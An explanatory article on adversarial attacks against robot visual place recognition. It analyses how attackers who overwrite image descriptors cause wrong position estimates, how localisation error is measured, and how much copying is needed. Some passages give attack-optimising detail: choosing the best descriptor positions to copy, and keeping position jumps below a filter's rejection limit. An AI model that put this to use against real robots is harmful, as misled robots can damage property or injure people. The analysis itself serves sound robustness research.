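# Adversarial attacks and attack detection in visual place recognition for robots

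## How a robot locates itself by matching images

Visual place recognition (VPR) is a method for estimating a robot's position from a camera image. The robot stores images from an earlier visit, each with the position where the camera took it. It finds the stored image that most resembles its current view and uses that image's position as an estimate of its own. Schubert, Neubert and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Place Recognition*, counted two papers with the phrase in their title for 2006 and 65 for 2022. Research on attacks against VPR is much newer. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a recognition system that makes its output wrong. An attack on VPR produces a wrong position estimate, and a robot that steers by it can turn at the wrong corner or lose its route.

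The simplest use of VPR is teach-and-repeat navigation, in which an operator drives the robot along a route once and the robot then follows it by itself. VPR also helps robots that have no map yet and must build one while locating themselves in it, a task known as simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). The robot estimates its own motion as it goes, and small errors accumulate and gradually distort the map. When the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can link the new observation to the old one and correct everything in between. This is called loop closure. A false loop closure links two different places, and the correction then damages the map. Designers once tuned VPR to avoid even a single false closure. According to Schubert and colleagues, newer methods of map optimisation tolerate some false closures, so finding enough true ones now matters more. That tolerance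 presumably requires the true closures to outweigh the false ones, which is less likely under attack than when false closures occur by accident.

VPR is also useful where satellite navigation fails. Tall buildings and valleys block or reflect the signals, and indoors or in caves there may be no signal at all. VPR can replace satellite navigation in these places, or serve as a backup against outages and deliberate jamming. Its position estimate is coarse because it is always the position of a stored image. A system that needs the camera's exact position and orientation can use VPR to pick a handful of candidate images, then run the computationally demanding geometric calculations only on those.

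### From camera image to steering command

*Fast and Robust Teach-and-Repeat Navigation Using MixVPR Visual Place Recognition* (Truhlařík, Pivoňka and Přeučil, 2026) describes MixTaR, a complete teach-and-repeat system that uses VPR on a working robot. In the teaching phase, an operator drives a four-wheeled robot that has one forward-facing camera. The system stores images at intervals of travelled distance, with shorter intervals in turns, where the view changes fast. It shrinks each image to 320 by 320 pixels and feeds it to a neural network called MixVPR, which outputs a descriptor, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the whole image. The robot saves each descriptor with the distance travelled since the start, and these records form the reference database.

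In the repeating phase, the camera takes a new image, the query image, and the same network turns it into a descriptor of the same length. The computer compares this descriptor with those in the database and selects the closest matches. Each match is stored with its distance along the route, and a VPR system on its own would report the distance for the best match.

MixTaR limits the effect of a single wrong match by keeping many guesses about the robot's position, called particles. It moves them all forward as the wheels turn and gives more weight to those close to the recognised images. The average of the five best particles becomes the position estimate. A long run of matches to the same wrong stretch of the route would affect the estimate more, because particles there would keep gaining weight.

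Finally, to steer the robot, the system fetches the stored image closest to the estimated position and matches small regions of it with regions of the current view. Each matched pair gives a horizontal shift, and the most common shift determines how far the controller turns the robot. Feature extraction, search and shift computation together took about 65 milliseconds per image on the test robot. On a 150-metre outdoor route with people walking across the camera's view, the robot strayed from the taught path by an average of 5 centimetres at seven measured points.

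The same network produces the descriptor and the features used for steering, so a change to the camera image can disturb both the position estimate and the steering. A change to the finished descriptor directly affects only the position estimate, but a wrong position will also make the robot steer by the wrong stored image.

### A match worked by hand

*DC-VLAQ* (2026) describes the general method. An encoder turns the image into a set of local features, each a list of numbers about one part of the image. An aggregation function condenses these features into one descriptor. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the stored descriptor closest to the query image's.

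Closeness usually means Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two descriptors. Suppose a robot has stored four images along a route through an office, each with a descriptor of three numbers instead of thousands. Its camera takes a query image whose descriptor is (0.48, 0.80, 0.36).

| Stored image | Position on route | Descriptor | Distance to query |
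|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0 m | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 1.020 |
| Corridor | 10 m | (0.60, 0.80, 0.00) | 0.379 |
| Kitchen | 20 m | (0.00, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.681 |
| Stairwell | 30 m | (0.80, 0.00, 0.60) | 0.894 |

For the corridor, the differences are −0.12, 0 and 0.36. Their squares add up to 0.144, and the square root is 0.379, the smallest value in the table, so the robot reports its position as 10 metres. If it is at 11 metres, its along-track error, the distance along the route between its estimated and true positions, is 1 metre.

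All the descriptors here have length one, meaning the squares of their numbers sum to one. Real systems commonly scale descriptors this way. Some systems measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two descriptors instead of by distance. For descriptors of length one, both measures give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals two minus twice the cosine.

A real database may hold thousands of images. In the setup described in *NetVLAD* (Arandjelović, Gronat and colleagues, 2015), the system computes their descriptors offline, so only the query image has to pass through the network while the robot moves.

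### The models

Six networks recur in the research on attacks and defences. They differ most in how they aggregate local features into a descriptor.

NetVLAD is the oldest of these methods. It assigns each local feature to a set of clusters with different weights, then adds up the weighted differences between the features and each cluster's centre. Arandjelović and colleagues trained the whole network for place recognition on Google Street View images that show the same places at different times.

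*Learning with Average Precision*, by Revaud, Almazán and colleagues, presents AP-GeM, which condenses the features by a generalised form of averaging. Its novelty was that training optimises a score for the ranking of a large batch of images at once, whereas earlier methods compared a few images at a time.

*MixVPR* (Ali-bey, Chaib-draa and Giguère, 2023) describes a network that builds its image descriptor without clusters. The network produces many feature maps, each covering the entire image, and small fully connected networks mix the information within each map. The descriptor has 4,096 numbers, while the NetVLAD version in the same comparison has 32,768.

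The newer models mostly build on DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels. *Optimal Transport Aggregation for Visual Place Recognition* (Izquierdo and Civera, 2023) combines it with an aggregation method called SALAD. SALAD treats assigning features to clusters as a problem of distributing goods among destinations, and it puts features that carry no information about the place, such as those of the sky, in a "dustbin". Its full descriptor has 8,448 numbers.

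*BoQ* (Ali-bey, Chaib-draa and Giguère, 2024) introduces bag of queries (BoQ), a method that learns a fixed set of vectors and uses them to extract relevant information from the local features of every image. These vectors, called "queries", are part of the network and are separate from query images.

*SuperVLAD*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, presents a simplified version of NetVLAD. It removes the cluster centres, which may fit the training images but not a new environment, and uses only four clusters. Each cluster contributes 768 numbers, for a total of 3,072.

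Methods of this kind have improved greatly. One standard test, Nordland, consists of film from the front of a train in all four seasons. In Izquierdo and Civera's comparison, NetVLAD ranked a correct image first for 32.6% of the queries, and SALAD did so for 76.0%. However, seasonal changes such as snow are not designed to fool a model. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) points out that researchers had studied the robustness of these models against natural changes of this sort but not against adversarial ones.

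### When two places look alike

A descriptor should stay nearly the same when the light, weather or viewing angle changes but differ between places, and these two goals are in tension. Perceptual aliasing occurs when two different places produce similar images or descriptors.

Office corridors often look alike. Suppose the building in the example has a second corridor, 60 metres along the route, with the same doors, carpet and ceiling lights as the first. The robot has stored an image there too, with the descriptor (0.60, 0.64, 0.48). The query from 11 metres is 0.233 from this descriptor and 0.379 from that of the true corridor. The robot therefore reports 60 metres, an error of 49 metres, even though nobody has attacked it. It cannot detect the error from the distance, because the wrong match is closer than the right one. Some robots therefore carry an integrity monitor, a separate component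 that predicts whether a position estimate lies within a set tolerance.

Better networks have not eliminated perceptual aliasing. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Visual Place Recognition Through Multimodal Semantic Knowledge Integration*, still list it among the difficulties for current methods, and Lu and colleagues consider it especially hard to handle together with changes in appearance when a system relies on a single compact descriptor. Consecutive images from a moving robot show neighbouring places, so matching whole sequences can help, as can a particle filter like MixTaR's, which uses the same fact. Both approaches can still fail in a long corridor that looks the same from end to end, because the images taken near a misleading one are also misleading.

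An attacker can try to cause aliasing deliberately. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) designed attacks to make a query resemble a different place in the robot's database.

### A ranking instead of a label

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" and "pedestrian", and computes a score for each. An attacker changes the image until a wrong class outscores the right one.

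VPR has no fixed list of classes, so an operator can take the robot to a new building and fill a new database without retraining the network. The system ranks the stored images by how closely they match the query image and returns the first. Usually several stored images count as correct because they were taken within a set distance of the query's true position. Kira and colleagues therefore define a successful attack as one that leaves none of the correct images in first place. The attacker has to make any one wrong image rank above every correct one, however poorly it matches in absolute terms.

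The four-image table shows how small a change to the query's descriptor can cause a wrong match. The corridor is the right match, at a distance of 0.379, and the kitchen comes second, at 0.681. Shifting the descriptor by 0.157 in the right direction puts it equally far from both, and any further shift in that direction makes the kitchen the closest match. The shift is smaller than the gap between the two distances because it lengthens one while shortening the other. Each additional place in the database is another possible wrong match, and matching the query to a near-twin of the true place, like the second corridor, may take hardly any shift. Storing more images of the true place makes the attack harder, because the wrong image must be closer to the query than all of them.

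The lack of labels also makes attacks somewhat harder. Many attacks on classifiers work by increasing the loss, the number that training minimizes, which for a classifier depends on the score of the correct class. Developers typically train VPR networks on a triplet loss instead, which compares an image with a second image of the same place and a third from elsewhere. This loss is small when the first image is closer to the second than to the third. To increase it, an attacker must first choose stored images to serve as the second and third. Malone and colleagues add that an attacker who does not know where the robot is has to start from the system's own first estimate, which may already be wrong.

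### What an attacker can reach, know and want

An attacker can interfere at several points between the scene and the position estimate. Placing a poster or patterned object in front of the camera requires no access to the robot's electronics. Such physical attacks are generally easier to deploy than digital ones, but also easier to notice. An attacker with access to the robot's software might alter the images before they reach the network, or overwrite numbers in the descriptor the network outputs.

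The reference database is the last point of access. An attacker who can rewrite it controls every answer, but Malone and colleagues argue that a robot would probably store something so important as read-only data, and Kira and colleagues assume the same. Read-only data can still leak, and an attacker who can read the stored descriptors can copy numbers from one of them into the query's descriptor. An attacker without that access might copy numbers from earlier queries.

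Apart from access, attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate how each pixel affects the descriptor. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but can compute the attack on a different model and use it against the target, which is called a transfer attack. Copying from the database fits neither "white-box" nor "black-box" well, as Malone and colleagues observe, because it requires the robot's data but no understanding of its network.

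The white-box case could arise in practice. Developers publish the trained weights of the leading VPR models, and according to Kira and colleagues, users deploy the models as released. Anyone who guesses which model a robot runs can therefore download a copy. The attacker in their study also has the database's stored descriptors. This is a stronger assumption, though someone who had walked the same route with a camera could perhaps approximate them.

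Attackers also have different goals. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the robot reports any wrong place. Malone and colleagues concentrate on these attacks because they resemble the signal jamming and spoofing that vehicles already face. In a targeted attack, the robot must report one particular wrong place, for instance the junction before a turn, so that it turns too early. The image of that place has to match the robot's view better than every other image in the database. An attacker could also use evasion, which keeps the system from recognising a chosen place at all. For a robot that is building a map, this would mean a missed loop closure.

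Attackers who alter the image stream usually work under a limit on how much they may change, so that the result still looks normal to a person. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change allowed to each colour value in a pixel, written as a fraction of the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Under 1/255, it may move by a single step, which nobody would see. The budget does not limit how many values change. An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 307,200 colour values, and the attacker may change every one in whichever direction helps the attack most.

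Such a budget makes little sense for a poster in the scene, because the poster can completely replace the pixels it covers. A poster attack is limited instead by the area the poster occupies, and an attack on the descriptor is limited by the share of the descriptor's numbers that the attacker overwrites.

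## How localisation error is measured

Malone and colleagues measure an attack's damage as along-track error in metres. Computer vision researchers more often report Recall@1, the share of queries whose best match lies within a set distance of the true position. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Distance along the route

The along-track error of a query is the absolute difference between the distance travelled at the matched position and at the true position. The distance travelled is 0 at the first reference position. At each later one, it is the sum of the distances between consecutive reference positions up to that point, in the order the robot passed them.

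Suppose a robot drives down one aisle of a warehouse and back up the next, storing images at four points whose coordinates in metres are (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 3) and (0, 3). The points are 10, 3 and 10 metres apart in sequence, so their distances along the route are 0, 10, 13 and 23 metres. If the robot is at the first point and VPR matches its query to the last, the along-track error is 23 metres, although the two points are only 3 metres apart in a straight line. The along-track error is the useful measure for a robot repeating a taught route, because this mismatch would make the robot act as if it had reached the end of the route while it was still at the start.

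Measuring localisation error requires knowing the robot's position more accurately than VPR can estimate it. Claxton, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates*, built a 3D map of each test environment with a laser scanner and located the robot within that map. The error also depends on the spacing of the stored images. If they are 10 metres apart, even the best match can be 5 metres off.

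Malone and colleagues abbreviate along-track error as "ATE" in one of their tables. Elsewhere in robotics, ATE usually means absolute trajectory error, which compares a whole estimated path with the true path in space, so the two measures are not comparable.

### One bad match in ten

A test produces one error per query, and researchers usually summarise these errors by their mean, median and maximum. If nine of ten queries have an error of 0.1 metres and the tenth has an error of 35 metres, the mean is 3.59 metres, but the median, the middle value when the errors are sorted by size, is still 0.1 metres. The table shows how the summaries change as more of the ten queries have a 35-metre error.

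| Queries with a 35 m error | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 of 10 | 3.59 m | 0.10 m | 35 m |
| 4 of 10 | 14.06 m | 0.10 m | 35 m |
| 6 of 10 | 21.04 m | 35 m | 35 m |

The median error barely changes until half the queries are wrong, then rises sharply. In the main experiment by Malone and colleagues, the attacker altered about 40% of the queries on average, and many of those still matched the right place, so the median could hardly have changed. A low median under attack means only that most estimates were still good, and a robot can get lost on the others.

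Every wrong match affects the mean, but the mean does not separate how often errors occur from how large they are. Ten errors of 3.59 metres, which would mean the robot's position estimate is always slightly wrong, give the same mean as the second row of the table. In that row, the estimate is nearly always right but occasionally places the robot in another part of the building.

Some studies report a figure between the median and the maximum. *From Open Waters to Enclosed Cabins* (2026), which tests place recognition inside a ship, uses the 90% quantile, the value that nine errors in ten do not exceed, to measure worst-case behaviour. A single extreme error cannot distort it. However, an attack that misplaces 5% of the queries may not change it either, so it is a poor measure of the worst case under attack.

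### The Office and Campus routes

Malone and colleagues ran their main experiment on two image sets that Claxton and colleagues had recorded at the Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane. The Office images come from inside a robotics laboratory and the Campus images from outdoor paths. The test routes are about 70 and 160 metres long. A small wheeled robot drove the routes at an average of half a metre per second and took ten images per second, so neighbouring images are about 5 centimetres apart. With this spacing, errors as small as 10 or 20 centimetres are possible.

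The errors below are for a robot under attack with no means of detecting it.

| Route | Model | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | AP-GeM | 0.83 m | 0.10 m | 34.67 m |
| Office | NetVLAD | 1.35 m | 0.13 m | 35.50 m |
| Office | SALAD | 0.60 m | 0.11 m | 35.32 m |
| Campus | AP-GeM | 1.03 m | 0.20 m | 81.70 m |
| Campus | NetVLAD | 1.44 m | 0.18 m | 81.59 m |
| Campus | SALAD | 0.65 m | 0.19 m | 80.80 m |

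The maximum errors are all close to half the length of the route. This would be explained by a closed loop on which the error is the shorter of the two distances between the true and reported positions. On a 70-metre loop, for example, a robot at 5 metres that reports 65 metres is 60 metres off in one direction but only 10 in the other, so its error is 10 metres, and no error can exceed 35 metres. On an open route, the worst errors of all three models would be close to half the route's length in both environments only by coincidence.

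Still, the loop is an inference from the numbers, since Malone and colleagues do not describe the routes as closed. Claxton and colleagues mention loops only in a footnote, as a complication their equations leave out. Their maxima for these routes reach 148 metres, far more than half of 160, so they apparently did not measure the shorter way round.

If the ceiling is real, the maximum error is nearly useless for comparing models or attacks. A single match to the far side of the loop reaches the ceiling, and stronger or more frequent attacks can't raise the maximum any further. SALAD's mean error on the Office route is less than half of NetVLAD's, yet their maxima differ by only 18 centimetres. Even without a ceiling, the maximum depends on a single image. NetVLAD's largest error on Oxford RobotCar, a set of images from a car driven repeatedly through Oxford, was 3,584 metres before any attack.

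A loop also makes it possible to estimate how many matches were badly wrong. A system that chose stored images at random would be off by a quarter of the loop on average, or 17.5 metres on the Office route and 40 on Campus. If the bad matches are spread evenly around the loop and all other matches have an error equal to the median, NetVLAD's mean error on the Office route corresponds to about 7% bad matches, and its slightly higher mean on Campus to only about 3%. These figures are rough, but they show why mean errors in metres need care when routes differ in length. The same share of bad matches adds more than twice as many metres to the mean on Campus as on the Office route.

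### Recall@1 and its tolerances

Recall@1 counts only whether an error is within a tolerance, regardless of its size. Recall@K is the share of queries with at least one correct image among the K best matches. *Long-Term Visual Localization in Dynamic Benthic Environments* (2026), a study of underwater images, explains that Recall@K became the standard measure because robots typically check the highest-ranked candidates geometrically before using one, so VPR succeeds if a correct image is among them. K has to be 1 for a robot that relies directly on the best match.

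The tolerance varies widely, sometimes for the same dataset. Kira and colleagues use 25 metres for two sets of street images, MSLS and Pitts30k. *DisPlace* (2026), a method for combining several reference images of each place, uses a stricter tolerance than Kira and colleagues on the Nordland railway images and a looser one than Malone and colleagues on RobotCar.

| Dataset | Study | A match is correct if it lies within |
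|---|---|---|
| Ship interior | *From Open Waters to Enclosed Cabins* | 0.5 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | Malone and colleagues | 3 m |
| Oxford RobotCar | *DisPlace* | 5 frames, about 5 m |
| MSLS and Pitts30k | Kira and colleagues | 25 m |
| Nordland | Kira and colleagues | 10 frames either way |
| Nordland | *DisPlace* | the exact frame |

A tolerance of 25 metres suits a city, but on a 70-metre loop it would cover 50 of the 70 metres, so a system guessing at random would score 71%. The tolerance is also usually measured in a straight line, so in the warehouse example the match to the wrong end of the route would count as correct.

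The tolerance also affects what counts as a successful attack. Under a 25-metre rule, an attack that shifts the estimate by 20 metres fails. Claxton and colleagues, considering deliveries, set tolerances of 0.5 metres indoors and 1 metre outdoors, and for such a robot the same shift would be a serious error.

Some errors counted by Recall@1 are not real errors. *To Match or Not to Match* (2025) examined matches counted as wrong in several street datasets and found pairs of images that looked like the same place but had GPS labels more than 50 metres apart, probably because the labels were wrong. Other matches fell just outside the 25-metre limit. The study recalculated its results with a 100-metre limit to see how much they depended on that choice.

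Two systems with the same Recall@1 can make errors of very different sizes. Suppose each has an error of 0.1 metres on nine queries in ten, but on the tenth the first system is off by 4 metres and the second by 35. With a tolerance of 3 metres, both have a Recall@1 of 90%, but their mean errors are 0.49 and 3.59 metres. Raising the tolerance to 5 metres would increase the first system's Recall@1 to 100% and leave the second's at 90%.

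The RobotCar results of Malone and colleagues contain a more extreme case. NetVLAD had a Recall@1 of 68.0% on unaltered images, and SALAD had 67.9% on attacked images, but their mean along-track errors were 103.6 and 2.43 metres respectively. Both systems were wrong for about a third of the queries, so NetVLAD's wrong matches must have been more than 300 metres off on average and SALAD's less than 8. Recall@1 does not measure this difference.

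### What the robot does with an error

Along-track error measures only position along the route, so a robot with zero along-track error can still be half a metre too far left or facing a wall. Claxton and colleagues kept sideways error small by making the robot retrace the reference route using its laser scanner. They expect that sideways shifts in real use would make it harder to predict which matches are wrong. Other researchers include heading in the tolerance. *Benchmarking Visual Localization for Autonomous Navigation* (Suomela, Kalliola and colleagues, 2022) counts an estimate as correct at its strictest level only if it is within 0.25 metres and 2 degrees of the true position and heading.

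The calculation also drops the sign of the error, which can determine the outcome. In one experiment by Claxton and colleagues, the robot stopped as soon as an accepted estimate placed it at or beyond its goal. A single wrong match that far ahead would end the trip early, while a wrong match to a place behind the robot would let it keep driving.

The mean and median also don't depend on the order of the errors. At ten images per second and half a metre per second, a hundred bad matches in a row leave the robot without a valid position for 5 metres, while a hundred scattered along the Campus route each mislead it only for a moment. *VPR-Bench* (2020), a collection of tests for VPR methods, therefore records the distances between successive correct matches. It argues that a moderately precise method with evenly spread correct matches is more useful to a robot than a highly precise one with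 bunched matches. Malone and colleagues address the problem by also recording the longest unbroken run of attacked queries.

Averages over a whole route can hide bad stretches even without an attack. *Automatic Map Density Selection for Locally-Performant Visual Place Recognition* (2026) divided routes into segments and calculated Recall@1 for each. In one case the average was 91.94%, but only 1% of the segments had a perfect score. An attacker who knew the weak segments could target them and barely change the average.

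Suomela and colleagues used a simulated car to test whether a robot acts on a wrong estimate. NetVLAD or AP-GeM selected five stored images, a second stage calculated the car's exact position from them, and a filter combined the result with the motion measured at the wheels. The filter discarded any visual estimate more than 20 metres from its existing estimate of the car's position. Whenever a localisation error caused a crash, the simulator put the car back on the route. The failure rate was the number of these restarts per kilometre.

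Recall and failure rate were strongly correlated, but only above a certain level of recall. In one of the two simulated towns, recall at the strictest tolerance had to exceed 60% before the camera improved on wheel measurements alone, and a rise from 40% to 50% made almost no difference. The car could also fail less often when the visual estimates got worse. As the researchers darkened this town, the failure rate for NetVLAD combined with one type of local feature rose to 32.5 per kilometre, then fell to 19.9 in near darkness because the errors had become so large that the filter rejected more of the estimates. That was close to the rate of 17.9 for wheel measurements alone.

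On a robot whose filter rejects position jumps above a set limit, a jump of 80 metres may do less harm than one of 15 metres, even though it adds over five times as much to the mean along-track error. An attacker who knew the limit would aim to stay just below it.

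## Attacks that overwrite part of the image descriptor

An attacker who can write to the robot's memory can change the descriptor without altering the camera image. Malone and colleagues tested eight attacks of this kind on AP-GeM, NetVLAD and SALAD. Each replaces some of the numbers in the query's descriptor. The new numbers come from four sources.

| Attack | New numbers | Access the attacker needs |
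|---|---|---|
| Flat | One random value, repeated at every chosen position | Write access to the query's descriptor |
| Random | A different random value at each position | The same |
| Query-based | The numbers at the same positions in an earlier query's descriptor | The same, plus a record of earlier queries |
| Reference-based | The numbers at the same positions in a randomly chosen stored descriptor | The same, plus read access to the database |

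Each attack has a scattered version, which overwrites positions throughout the descriptor, and a block version, which overwrites one localised stretch. The flat and random attacks follow earlier work on the cameras and laser scanners of self-driving cars. Malone and colleagues designed the other two for VPR, to cause perceptual aliasing.

The office with four stored images illustrates the reference-based attack. The query's descriptor was (0.48, 0.80, 0.36), and its best match was the corridor, at a distance of 0.379. If the attacker replaces the last of the three numbers with the kitchen's 0.80, the distance to the corridor grows to 0.809 and the distance to the kitchen falls from 0.681 to 0.520. The robot then reports 20 metres instead of 10.

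### Copies from the database do the most damage

To compare the attacks, Malone and colleagues overwrote 40% of every query's descriptor and plotted the along-track errors for each type of attack. The flat and random attacks had little effect on any of the three models, and the query-based attacks had a similar or slightly larger effect. The reference-based attacks were the strongest against every model and often caused large errors, especially on the Office route. For all the attacks, there was no substantial difference between scattering the new numbers and writing them in a block.

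A second test used a randomly chosen type of attack for each query and varied the share of the descriptor that the attack overwrote. The error rose sharply as that share increased from 40% to 50%.

Malone and colleagues offer short explanations for most of these findings but did not test those explanations. Basic geometry supports their explanation of the random attacks and suggests different reasons for some of the other results.

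### Why random numbers do so little

Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane they can form any angle. *High dimensional computing*, a tutorial by Neubert, Schubert and Schlegel on computing with very long vectors, illustrates this with a bet that two random vectors in 4,000 dimensions will be within 5 degrees of a right angle. The bet is safe because the typical deviation is only about 1 degree.

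Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two descriptors, which is 1 for identical descriptors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random numbers have a similarity near 0 to every stored descriptor, so they favour none of them. Malone and colleagues give this as the likely reason the flat and random attacks are weak. Malone, Hussaini and colleagues (2024) had used the same property in *A Hyperdimensional One Place Signature to Represent Them All*, an earlier paper on combining several descriptors of one place, where they argue that added noise has a negligible effect on the similarity between two descriptors of the same place.

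That argument is about adding random numbers to a descriptor. The attacks replace numbers, which also destroys information, but the conclusion still holds. If an attacker overwrites 40% of the positions, the query's similarity to every place, including the true one, falls by about 40%, so this loss doesn't change the ranking. For example, if the similarity was 0.8 for the true place and 0 for the others, the attack reduces 0.8 to 0.48. In a descriptor of 4,096 numbers, the random values typically shift each similarity by only 0.01, far too little to close the gap. They can reorder only stored images that were almost tied, such as neighbours 5 centimetres apart on the route, and confusing those does the robot little harm.

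The descriptors do not even need thousands of numbers for this. With 512, the random shift is still only about 0.03.

The size of the random values matters more. In a descriptor of 4,096 numbers scaled to length one, a typical number is about 0.016. Random values between 0 and 1 would be dozens of times larger and could shift each similarity by about 0.4, so among hundreds of images, a wrong one would nearly always be the best match. Overwriting even a single number would have the same effect if the new value were large enough. Malone and colleagues do not state the range they used, but the weak effect suggests that their values were of ordinary size. Oversized values would also be easy to detect, because they would push the descriptor's length above one.

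Neubert and colleagues also consider noise that is itself a vector from the database. They show that when a query is the sum of several stored vectors, a search returns exactly those vectors, given enough dimensions. Engineers can use this to store several things in one vector, but it also explains why the reference-based attack is dangerous. A stored descriptor may be nearly perpendicular to all the others, but it matches itself perfectly, so copying from it pulls the query towards one particular place.

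### How much an attacker has to copy

The simple model below, which does not come from Malone and colleagues, illustrates how large a share the attacker needs. In it, all descriptors have length one, and every part of a descriptor contributes equally to its similarity with another. Let s be the similarity between the query and the stored image of its true place, a the similarity between any two different places, and p the share of the query's numbers that the attacker overwrites.

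The attacker copies from the stored descriptor of a wrong place. The untouched part of the query contributes (1 − p)s to its similarity with the true place and (1 − p)a to its similarity with the wrong one. The copied part contributes pa to the first and p to the second, because the copied numbers match their source perfectly. The wrong place wins when

(1 − p)a + p > (1 − p)s + pa,

which is the same as

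p > (s − a) / (1 + s − 2a).

With s = 0.8 and a = 0, the attacker has to copy more than 44% of the numbers.

If the attacker copies from an earlier query instead, the copied numbers match the stored image of the wrong place only as well as any genuine query would. They contribute ps instead of p, and the condition becomes p > 0.5 whenever s > a.

The table gives the similarities for s = 0.8 and a = 0. Ranking by Euclidean distance gives the same best match, because the stored descriptors all have the same length.

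| Share overwritten | Similarity to true place | To wrong place, copying from database | To wrong place, copying from earlier query | To any wrong place, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.24 | about 0 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 | about 0 |
| 45% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 | about 0 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | about 0 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.48 | about 0 |

Neubert and Schubert (2021), in *Hyperdimensional computing as a framework for systematic aggregation of image descriptors*, splice vectors for a harmless purpose, to encode positions in an image. They assign random vectors to a left and a right marker, and encode a point between them by joining the first part of one vector to the last part of the other. A point a quarter of the way from the left marker to the right one takes three quarters of its numbers from the left marker's vector. The resulting vector's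 similarity to each marker's vector follows the share of numbers taken from that marker, as in the model.

Malone and colleagues conclude that the query-based attacks are weak because numbers from earlier queries act more like random noise than like perceptual aliasing. In the model, these numbers do pull the query towards another real place, but replacing 40% of the descriptor is not enough to make that place the best match. The two explanations predict different results at 60%, where noise would still be weak but copies of earlier queries would usually cause a match to the other place. Malone and colleagues report errors by type only at 40%, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Some of the copies may also have come from queries taken moments before, which show nearly the same place and can hardly mislead the robot.

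The values in the table overestimate the robot's resistance to the reference-based attack. By these values, copying 40% of the descriptor should narrowly fail, but it often succeeded in the experiment. Real queries vary in how well they match their true place, and when the match is poor, the attack can succeed with less copying. For example, with s = 0.6 and a = 0, copying 37.5% is enough.

### The jump between 40% and 50%

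Malone and colleagues suggest that the error jumps because original numbers no longer make up a majority of the query. In the model, a majority matters only when the attacker copies from an earlier query. An attacker who copies from the database can cause a wrong match by overwriting less than half of the descriptor whenever s is below 1, because the copied numbers match the database perfectly and the remaining original ones do not. If the attacker uses random values of ordinary size, the robot usually keeps the right match even with well over half of the descriptor overwritten.

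Malone and colleagues used box plots, which may make the jump look steeper than it is. The top of each box marks the error that a quarter of the values exceed. If they chose the eight attacks equally often, a quarter of the queries received a reference-based attack. While only those attacks succeed, at most a quarter of the errors are large, and the top of the box stays low. When some query-based attacks also succeed, at around 50%, the share of large errors passes a quarter and the top of the box rises sharply. This assumes that the boxes show errors for individual queries.

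The model can also be compared with the mean errors in the main experiment, where the attacker altered about 40% of the queries and overwrote between 10% and 50% of each descriptor. If all shares in that range were equally likely and only reference-based attacks above 44% succeeded, about 1.4% of all queries would get a badly wrong match. A threshold of 40% would give 2.5%. Applied to SALAD's mean errors, the rough estimate that gave 3% and 7% bad matches for NetVLAD gives about 1.2% on Campus and 2.8% on the Office route. SALAD's results are close to the model's, perhaps by luck. NetVLAD's 7% would require a threshold near 20%, unless many of its bad matches occurred without any attack.

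A better recognition model would give only limited protection. *A Hyperdimensional One Place Signature to Represent Them All* adds up descriptors of the same place from several visits in different light and weather. On an evening drive from Oxford RobotCar, this raised SALAD's Recall@1 to 87.1%, from 76.3% with the best single set of stored images. Such gains may well raise s, but even a perfect match (s = 1) only brings the threshold to 50%.

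### Why the Office was more vulnerable

According to Malone and colleagues, the reference-based attacks worked better in the Office because its corridors and repeated structures already look alike. The Office route is less than half as long as the Campus route, so errors there cannot get as large. If they judged the effect in metres, the share of wrong matches must have been considerably higher in the Office.

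In the model, raising a from 0 to 0.4 while s stays at 0.8 lowers the threshold only from 44% to 40%. But the experiment overwrote exactly 40%, so even a small difference between the two environments could determine whether many of the attacks succeeded. Pairs of very similar places matter more than the average similarity, because copying just over 25% of the descriptor is enough when a = 0.7.

The explanation is therefore plausible, but office queries may also have matched their own stored images less closely, for instance because people had moved furniture between the two visits. A drop in s from 0.8 to 0.6, with a = 0, lowers the threshold by more than the rise in a does. Malone and colleagues do not report the similarities that would show which effect was larger.

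Subtracting the average descriptor from every descriptor, as Neubert and Schubert do, is a standard way to reduce the similarity between different places, but it would not help here. It removes what all the places have in common, which separates matching pairs of images from non-matching ones more clearly and brings the descriptors of different places closer to perpendicular. In the model, it changes a = 0.4 and s = 0.8 to a = 0 and s = 0.67, but the attacker still needs 40%.

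### Attackers who choose what to copy

All eight attacks overwrite random positions in the descriptor, but an attacker who can read the database could choose the positions. If q, w and r are the numbers at one position in the descriptors of the query, the wrong place and the true place, replacing q with w improves the wrong place's match relative to the true place's by (w − q)(w − r). The attacker can calculate this product for every position and overwrite only those where it is largest.

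If the numbers in each descriptor follow a bell curve, with s = 0.8 and a = 0, copying the best 10% of them is enough, whereas copying at random positions takes 44%. The sharp rise between 40% and 50% applies to an attacker who uses nothing from the database except the copied numbers, so it does not mean that changes below 40% are safe.

Choosing the positions matters far more than whether they are scattered or adjacent. A similarity is a sum over all positions, so their order makes no difference, which would explain why the scattered and block versions performed almost equally. A block could do more harm if it overwrote an especially informative part of the descriptor. In SuperVLAD, for example, a block covering a quarter of the numbers could replace everything that one of the four clusters contributes. Malone and colleagues did not test that model.

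### Access inside the robot

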